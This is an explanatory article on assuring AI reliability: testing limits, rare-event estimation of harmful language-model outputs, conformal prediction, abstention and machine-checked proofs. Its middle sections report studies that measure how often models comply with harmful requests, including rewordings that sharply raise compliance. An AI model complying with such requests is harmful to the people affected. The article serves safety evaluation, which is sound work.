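An assessor needs ten times as many tests to lower the bound by a factor of ten. That is practical for reading postcodes but not for flying aircraft, where the usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. One test rig running day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a thousand rigs would take about 342. A change to the software would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that the old evidence still applied.

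Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider how long a program will keep working after $t$ hours without failure. If those hours are the only evidence, and all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will survive another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

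After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 10,000 without one, but only about one chance in 100,000 of running a billion. The program may be perfect, but the test cannot justify much confidence over periods longer than the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examine two ways around the problem. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix bugs, but reaching such low rates this way still takes far too much testing. They can also run separately written programs side by side for redundancy. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But showing by testing that joint failures are so rare takes as many hours as before. In experiments, separately written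 programs also tended to fail on the same inputs.

Redundancy is even less promising when the copies share training data. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimated the probability that they would all fail.

#### Evidence from outside the test

An assessor usually knows more about a program than its test record. Suppose that reviewers have studied a short program and its proof, and give a probability $\theta$ that it contains no faults at all. If it does contain faults, it fails at some unknown rate $\lambda$ and survives $T$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. A high rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a low rate does little harm. The product $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$, which combines the two effects, is never more than $1/(eT)$, where $e\approx2.718$.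 After $T$ hours without failure, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{eT}$$

With $\theta=0.99$, 3.7 million hours are enough to bring the expected failure rate down to one per billion hours, and a thousand rigs could complete them in about five months. Prior evidence can make the target reachable, although an expected rate is weaker than a 95% bound. But almost all of the confidence comes from the reviewers' 99% figure, which no feasible test could confirm. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could usually justify beliefs this strong.

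The same idea also helps justify a form of redundancy. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analyzed a complex program working alongside a simple one that may be perfect. They showed that the chance of both failing on an input is at most the complex program's failure probability times the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They didn't need to assume that the two fail independently, because whether a program is perfect doesn't depend on which input arrives.

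Bensalem and colleagues cite this work but doubt that a learned model could ever be the "possibly perfect" program, because its failures are too easy to find. The digit classifier has already made 100 mistakes, so its $\theta$ is zero. A learned model could still be the complex partner, and Bensalem and colleagues propose pairing it with a runtime monitor.

### The share of perturbations that cause an error

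Probabilities can also replace the worst case in the definition of robustness. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs mostly don't come from an adversary, and that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy a worst-case requirement. Their alternative is probabilistic robustness, which requires the network to be robust with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the input distribution. For a single image $x$, the corresponding quantity is the share of nearby images that receive a different answer:

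$$\rho(x)=P\big(N(x')\neq N(x)\big),\qquad x'\text{ drawn at random from within distance }r\text{ of }x$$

If the original answer was correct and the true digit stays the same throughout this region, $\rho(x)$ is the share of perturbations that cause an error.

A certified radius of at least $r$ guarantees that $\rho(x)=0$. In images with many pixels, however, $\rho(x)$ can be practically zero even when the certified radius is well below $r$. Consider a linear classifier whose margin depends equally on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and suppose that an attacker can flip its answer by moving every pixel in the worst direction by half of the permitted amount. If each pixel instead changes at random within the permitted range, most of the changes cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the chance of a flip below $e^{-98}$, or one in $10^{42}$, even though the classifier is fragile by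 the worst-case measure.

The appropriate measure depends on where the perturbations come from. $\rho(x)$ is a reasonable guide to the effects of dust on a scanner if the random changes used to calculate it resemble dust, because dust doesn't systematically push the input in the worst direction. It gives no assurance against someone who searches for that direction.

When a network has errors nearby, $\rho(x)$ also measures how common they are, whereas a verifier reports only that the property fails. This is the main advantage that Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) claim in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. However, random sampling almost never finds an error when errors make up a tiny share of the nearby inputs.

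#### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues' solution is multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Let $s(x')$ be the highest rival score minus the score of the original answer, so that the answer changes when $s$ reaches zero. For increasing levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$,

$$\rho(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\ \big|\ s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

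The method estimates one factor at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 perturbed images at random and set the first level so that the best 100 reach it. The first factor is 0.1.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 images again.
3. Move each copy at random in many small steps, rejecting any step that leaves the permitted region or takes $s$ back below the level. This spreads the copies out.
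4. Set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero.

If eight rounds each keep a tenth of the images, and 300 of the 1,000 images in the ninth reach zero, the estimate is $0.1^8\times0.3$, or three in a billion. Simple sampling would need about a billion images to find three such errors.

On benchmark problems, the method could reproduce the results of formal verification, and it also worked on larger networks. Finding an image that changes the answer proves that the network is unstable there, but finding none is only statistical evidence of stability. The result depends on the random moves reaching every pocket of errors. If a small pocket is surrounded by images with unremarkable scores, the method doesn't copy the images near it, so the estimate can be far too low.

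### Rare outputs of language models

Even very low failure rates matter for large language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur 2,500 times a day. The prompt that arrives is random, and so is the model's answer, because most products choose among likely words partly by chance.

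#### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first kind of randomness. They made the model always output its top-scoring token (a word or piece of a word) and estimated how often random inputs would produce a particular token. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of Python code. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

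One family of methods uses importance sampling. It draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change by weighting each input by its original probability $p(x)$:

$$P_{x\sim p}\big(M(x)=t\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the rare token. Suppose the token appears for one in ten inputs from $q$, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under the original distribution. The estimate is then $0.1\times10^{-5}$, or one in a million.

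The other family of methods works without searching for examples of the rare output. The better of its two methods runs the model on $n$ random inputs, records its internal values just before the output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This would be valid if the parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

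Importance sampling gave the best estimates, though both families beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the second family is promising, because the inputs that produce some rare outputs are too hard to find. For example, we can estimate the probability that the cryptographic function SHA-256 gives a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces that output.

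In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens on this benchmark and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multi-level splitting to the model's internal values. Their estimates were less biased than those from the recombined records, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. However, their method samples from a simplified distribution fitted to the internal values, and on strings of hexadecimal characters the mismatch caused some severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the method using recombined records scored better, so a safety auditor might reasonably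 prefer it.

#### Random answers to one prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's answer will be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to elicit harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

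Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to produce estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling. A small change to the model's internal values makes it more likely to comply, and importance weights correct the estimate for that change. An estimate for one prompt reveals little about another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of complying with one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in eight million, but a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 28%.

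Liu and colleagues apply splitting to unfinished answers, which leaves the model unchanged. At set points, their method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies some answers in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, even if the method groups the answers poorly.

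An unbiased estimate can still fall far below the true probability of failure, so it is not an upper bound. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, one with probability $10^{-6}$ and the other with probability $9\times10^{-6}$. An altered model makes the first failure common but produces the second only once in a million answers. A run of 1,000 answers will almost always miss the second failure and give an estimate of about $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the true total. About one run in 1,000 will include it, with a weight of 9, and give an estimate 900 times too high. The estimates average to the true total, but nearly every run makes the model look safer than it is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and tries to reduce it by changing the model's parameters in repeated steps.

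The rule of three bounds a model's failure rate when a test finds no failures, but it cannot show which of two such models fails less often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the example of a model that sometimes writes insecure code for comparing passwords, and a second version with extra training to prevent this. Two thousand answers from each version typically contain no failures. The rule then puts each failure rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, but this doesn't show whether the extra training helped. Finding out by direct sampling takes a few hundred thousand answers.

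Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate instead. They reverse the effect of the extra training, then push further in the same direction until failures are common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers then failed. They use those failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes along this path, and extend a straight line back to the original models. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The estimate is not a guarantee because it assumes the slope stays about the same all the way back, including where nobody has seen a failure.

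### From a test to a deployment

A developer may test a thousand prompts and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast how bad the worst of the later prompts will be. For each test prompt, they compute the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

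$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore help predict failures that didn't occur in it.

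To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From as few as 100 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000, mostly measured as the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful for planning, but they are too low too often to serve as a safety bound. The largest deployments were also less than a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas forecasting from a thousand prompts to billions would involve a factor of more than a million.

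Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast and predicted the worst case well. Their task was easier, because they randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the test set and the simulated deployment. Nearly every request in the deployment therefore had other versions of it in the test set.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the method of Jones and colleagues. The line fitted to the test scores must stay straight far beyond them, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Random sampling doesn't ensure that the test includes those prompts. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method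 on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example with a small model, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

A better forecasting formula may not help, because a model's scores on common prompts may carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself until its highest scores follow the line more closely. In an artificial game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

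## Guaranteeing a set of answers, or declining to answer

Tests on a sample can bound a model's failure probability, but they can't lower it. If the model may return several answers, or none, its users can choose an error rate in advance and make the output meet it. Meeting the rate is easy on its own, because a digit classifier that returns all ten digits for every image is never wrong. It is harder to return few digits and still include the right one as often as the users require.

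Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees its coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and requires no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard version needs a trained model and a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that nobody used in training. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

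1. Choose a score $V(x,y)$ for how badly answer $y$ fits input $x$. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the $N$ calibration examples.
3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort these scores from smallest to largest and let $\hat q$ be the score at position $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
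4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$:

$$C(x)=\{y : V(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

Suppose a classifier reads badly smudged digits and is often unsure. With 99 calibration images and 90% coverage, $k=100\times0.9=90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the classifier returns every digit to which it gives a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives an image a probability of 0.98 of being a 3, it returns only the 3. If it gives a slanted stroke 0.60 for a 1 and 0.38 for a 7, it returns both.

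The proof of coverage assumes that the 100 images, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same images is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof also assumes that no two scores are equal.

1. The new image has a correct label, and that label has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Together with the calibration scores, this makes 100 scores.
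2. Because the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The returned set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when its rank among the 100 is 90 or lower.
4. The probability of that is 90/100.

For other numbers, the same argument gives

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ <\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

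The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gives correct labels low probabilities, so $\hat q$ is high and the sets are large. Coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a model is useful. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 images, the true coverage is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%; with 9,999 images, the difference is about 0.3 points.

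High coverage needs many calibration examples. If $k$ is larger than $N$, there is no score at that position, and the method has to return every answer. At 90% coverage this happens with eight or fewer examples. A target of 99.9% needs at least 999 examples, and a target of one miss in a billion needs almost a billion, so conformal prediction doesn't remove the need for a large sample to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

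### Coverage by group

The main weakness is that coverage holds only on average over inputs. If students and Census Bureau employees write equal shares of the digits, 90% coverage could mean 98% for the employees' digits and 82% for the students'.

Users might prefer 90% coverage for each individual image. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) for the finding that this is infeasible without assumptions about the distribution. The reason resembles the oatmeal example. Almost any particular image is too rare to appear in the calibration set, so the method would behave almost the same way whether that image's true label was 0, 1 or any other digit. To reach 90% coverage in all ten cases, it would have to include each digit about 90% of the time. Its sets would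 then contain about nine of the ten digits on average, too many to be useful.

The usual reply is to guarantee coverage for groups of inputs. Developers divide the calibration examples into groups, such as students' and employees' digits, and calculate a separate threshold for each. The argument about ranks then works within each group, so for every group $g$

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\ \big|\ X\text{ belongs to }g\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

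This works only if the system can tell which group a new input belongs to and each group has enough calibration examples. Coverage is also still averaged within each group, so 90% coverage for the students' digits could mean 70% for their barred sevens.

### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so language models need a different kind of set. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes sampling several answers from the model and returning a selection that contains at least one correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. However, if none of the samples is correct for 15% of prompts, no method of choosing among them can meet a 90% guarantee. Readers also have to work out which answer is correct.

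Another option is to keep one answer and remove its doubtful claims. In an example from Rubashevskii and colleagues, a sentence that calls Paris the French capital and dates its founding to the 3rd century BC makes two claims. Software splits each answer into claims and gives every claim an uncertainty score. With 99 calibration answers, whose claims someone has checked, and a target of 90%, the method works as follows:

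1. In each calibration answer, find the false claim with the lowest uncertainty score. If an answer has no false claims, treat this score as infinite.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the tenth smallest as the threshold.
3. In a new answer, keep only the claims whose uncertainty is no higher than the threshold.

The new answer's lowest score for a false claim is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. If it ranks above tenth from the bottom, the filter removes every false claim, so the remaining text is entirely true at least 90% of the time.

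The filter can remove most of the true claims as well. Noh and colleagues compared three methods on answers to medical questions, most of which came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One method, by Mohri and Hashimoto, uses a single threshold for all answers, as above. Another, by Cherian and colleagues, adjusts the threshold to features of the question and answer. All three came within about one percentage point of each target, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

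| Target: answers with no false claims | Single threshold | Adjusted threshold | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

With a single threshold, the least uncertain false claim in each calibration answer determines that answer's score, so a few confident errors can make the threshold very strict. Noh and colleagues instead estimate the probability that all the kept claims are true together. They sort the claims from most to least likely to be true, using estimates from three language models, and compute a running product of the probabilities. For claims at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. Because calibration sets the threshold, the guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor. The method still discarded half of the claims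 at the 90% target.

Here too, a guarantee that holds on average can fail for particular topics. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 answers on each of eight topics with Gemma-3 12B, a small open model, and set a coverage target of 80%. A single threshold met the target overall, but coverage ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films. Separate thresholds for each topic brought every topic to between 79% and 81%. A method that predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt, without knowing the topic, did almost as well, at 78% to 81%. But like the single threshold, it removed about four in five of the correct claims.

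A filter that deletes everything also meets the target, because an empty answer contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that filtered answers were often empty or uninformative at high targets, even when the model had received a reference text with the necessary information. The paper recommends also reporting how many answers are non-empty, and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question. It also found that small models that check whether the reference text supports a claim matched or beat language models at scoring claims for the filter, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

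### Conformal risk control

Requiring every remaining claim to be true treats one error as seriously as ten. Conformal risk control instead bounds the expected value of a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an output is. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$ when the threshold is $\tau$. The method chooses the least strict threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

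The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. If the examples are exchangeable and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss on the new example is at most $\alpha$. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 whenever a set misses the correct digit, this allows nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

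*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for answers about images, bounds the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. This is a weaker guarantee, because a 10% limit allows every ten-claim answer to contain one false claim. A stricter threshold can also increase the loss, which here is the share of false claims. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises that share from a third to a half. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

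They also object to removing individual claims from an argument, because later steps may depend on them. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, "coherent factuality", which keeps a reasoning step only if the steps it relies on are also kept. This requires knowing how the steps depend on each other, which may be impossible in practice.

Emmenegger and colleagues accept or reject whole answers instead. For each prompt, they sample 20 answers, multiply the claim scores within each answer and discard any answer whose product is below a threshold. They add an abstention, such as "I don't know", with a fixed weight of 10%, then choose at random between it and the remaining answers. If all 20 answers remain, the system abstains 10% of the time. If only two remain, it abstains 53% of the time.

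On mathematics problems, removing claims left a very high share of solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. The whole-answer method declined to answer more often as the target rose, but the solutions it returned were more often complete. On biographies, where a partial answer can still be useful, an AI judge rated heavily cut text above a refusal, so removing claims scored better overall.

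### Selective prediction

A model can also use selective prediction, giving its single best answer when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. The two basic measures of selective prediction are the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers. Many researchers call the share answered "coverage", but it differs from the coverage of a set.

Suppose the example digit classifier answers only when its top probability is at least 0.9. On 10,000 test images it then answers 9,000 and misreads ten. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.11%, but people have to read the other 1,000 images. If the developers chose the cutoff before the test, the error rate among answered images is at most 0.19%, with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial bound. A higher cutoff usually reduces both the errors and the share answered. A cutoff helps only if the model tends to be more confident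 when it is right, and it can't remove mistakes made with full confidence.

Conformal methods can also set a rule for abstaining, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that these methods limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. A model that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit, because it gives wrong answers to only 5% of all questions.

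#### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right had a better expected score. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

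$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. A model that is right 80% of the time on such questions should answer at the 75% target, where it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain at the 90% target, where answering would lose it 1 point on average.

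Most earlier tests with penalties didn't state the penalty to the model, so its developers had to guess how cautious to make it. With a stated target, one model can do best at every level of caution. Kalai and colleagues also want to add targets to the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others still reward guessing. A post-trained model could follow such a rule despite the lower bounds on base models' errors, but the rule is an incentive and not a guarantee, because a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer too often.

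#### How well language models abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. They compared the scores each model gave to the most likely first token of an answer and of an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. In 97.6% of cases, this measure matched what the model then wrote.

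The models' internal values contained better information about when to abstain than the models' own scores did. A small classifier that used values from a few of each model's components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the scores, and wrongly abstained less often. Nguyen and colleagues found similar gains in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. These models are still small, but the paper cites other evaluations in which leading models also failed to abstain reliably.

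Terven and colleagues tested whether one model, Qwen3-14B, could meet stated confidence targets of 65% and 85% on two sets of factual questions. They compared three approaches. The first simply gave the model the target. The second asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that estimate using 500 TriviaQA questions, and withheld answers below the target. The third trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 labelled examples from TriviaQA. The results, combined over both targets, were:

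| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Model's own adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the trained judge allowed more answers than the model's own confidence did, with fewer errors, and it met both targets. At the 85% target, 11.3% of the allowed answers were wrong, within the permitted 15%. On NQ-Open, 33.8% were wrong at the same target, and the system scored slightly worse overall than one that never answers. Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself by rewarding correct answers and penalizing mistakes, but the variations they tried produced no consistent improvement.

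Some of these errors are due to strict grading, because the software accepted only answers that matched a reference list. When a person reviewed 150 responses with ChatGPT's help, 40 that the software had marked wrong were right. Correcting them barely changed the improvement on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the corrections moved the trained judge's score so close to zero that it is no longer clear from the data whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining.

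## Checking each output instead of the model

A model that abstains relies on an estimate of its own accuracy, and that estimate can be wrong. For some questions, though, the answer can include evidence that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the model. Suppose a model has to split 8,051 into two smaller factors and returns 83 and 97. Finding the factors takes some searching, but a program can check them with one multiplication. If the product is 8,051 and neither factor is 1, the answer is right, even if the model guessed it or contains a backdoor. Otherwise the checker rejects the answer, so the user may get no answer but never gets a wrong one.

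This depends on the checker's soundness. Write $V(x,y,\pi)=1$ if the checker accepts answer $y$ to question $x$ on the evidence $\pi$. The checker is sound if

$$V(x,y,\pi)=1\ \Rightarrow\ y\text{ is a correct answer to }x,\qquad\text{for every }x,\,y\text{ and }\pi$$

Unlike a certified radius, this is a deterministic guarantee of correctness. It covers every question, including kinds absent from the model's training data, because the proof is about the checker, which is a short conventional program. Developers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the proof. But a sound checker may reject every answer the model produces.

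### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematical theorems suit this approach well. Someone states the theorem in Lean's formal language, a model writes a proof, and Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a very large example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a Lean version in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A model that writes 13 million lines will make mistakes, but Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to read every line.

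A proof can pass the kernel's check without establishing the intended theorem. Lean lets users declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, and a false axiom can make anything provable. A model could also prove a different theorem from the intended one. Anthropic reports that Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate comparator program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

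### Self-proving models

For some questions, no known form of evidence is as short as a pair of factors, but a checker can still get evidence by asking its own questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In the standard definition, which *iSMC* (2026) gives, an "honest prover" and a "verifier" exchange messages for a set number of rounds, and the verifier may make random choices. *iSMC* describes a verification tool that certifies its results this way.

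Suppose a model claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

1. Secretly pick one of the two networks at random and shuffle the labels on its points.
2. Show the shuffled copy to the model and ask which network it came from.
3. Repeat this 20 times, and accept the claim only if every reply is right.

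If the structures differ, a capable enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so each reply is right half the time. A false claim then survives 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. This soundness is statistical, but the randomness comes from the verifier's own choices, so it doesn't depend on a representative sample or on the operational profile.

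In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training models to act as the prover. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed, sound verifier. In the notation used for failure probability,

$$P_{x\sim Op}\big(N(x)\text{ is correct and }V\text{ accepts it}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the tolerated share of inputs without a proven answer. The model learns to produce proofs from examples, so its success rate is an average over inputs like those in training, and it may fail completely on unusual ones. Soundness holds for every input, because it belongs to the verifier and nobody trained the verifier. On unusual inputs, the model may therefore leave many questions without a proven answer, but the verifier doesn't start accepting wrong ones.

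The researchers describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted a correct answer. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it comes after transcript learning.

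They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18. The model has to return 18 along with two multipliers, such as 4 and −5, and the verifier checks that

$$4\times252-5\times198=18$$

and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. This proves that 18 is the greatest common divisor. No multipliers could make the verifier accept 6, because every combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

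A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to give the right answer for almost all pairs of numbers up to 10,000. It was less reliable at proving its answers, so most of its failures were right answers without a valid proof. After transcript learning, the model produced proofs that the verifier accepted for about 60% of pairs, and reinforcement learning raised this to 78%. The rate reached 96% when the transcripts also contained the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the multipliers.

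Euclid's algorithm solves this problem perfectly without training, so a network isn't needed for it. The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers when examples of proofs are available, but harder problems often lack such examples.

### Proofs about compiled programs

Much of what language models now produce is software, and a program can also come with a proof that it meets its specification. Until recently, writing such a proof was rarely worth the effort. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with only about 8,700 lines of C code. Experts took years to prove that it does exactly what its specification requires.

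Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs "fuzz tests" that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes.

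According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems and proved them for 239 of the tests' starting points. It proved that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers expected always to hold). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives their total length as a billion lines.

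The work took a few weeks and uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude patched them, so some of the proofs cover repaired versions of the code. Other targets remained unproved, and Anthropic said it would publish specifications for them.

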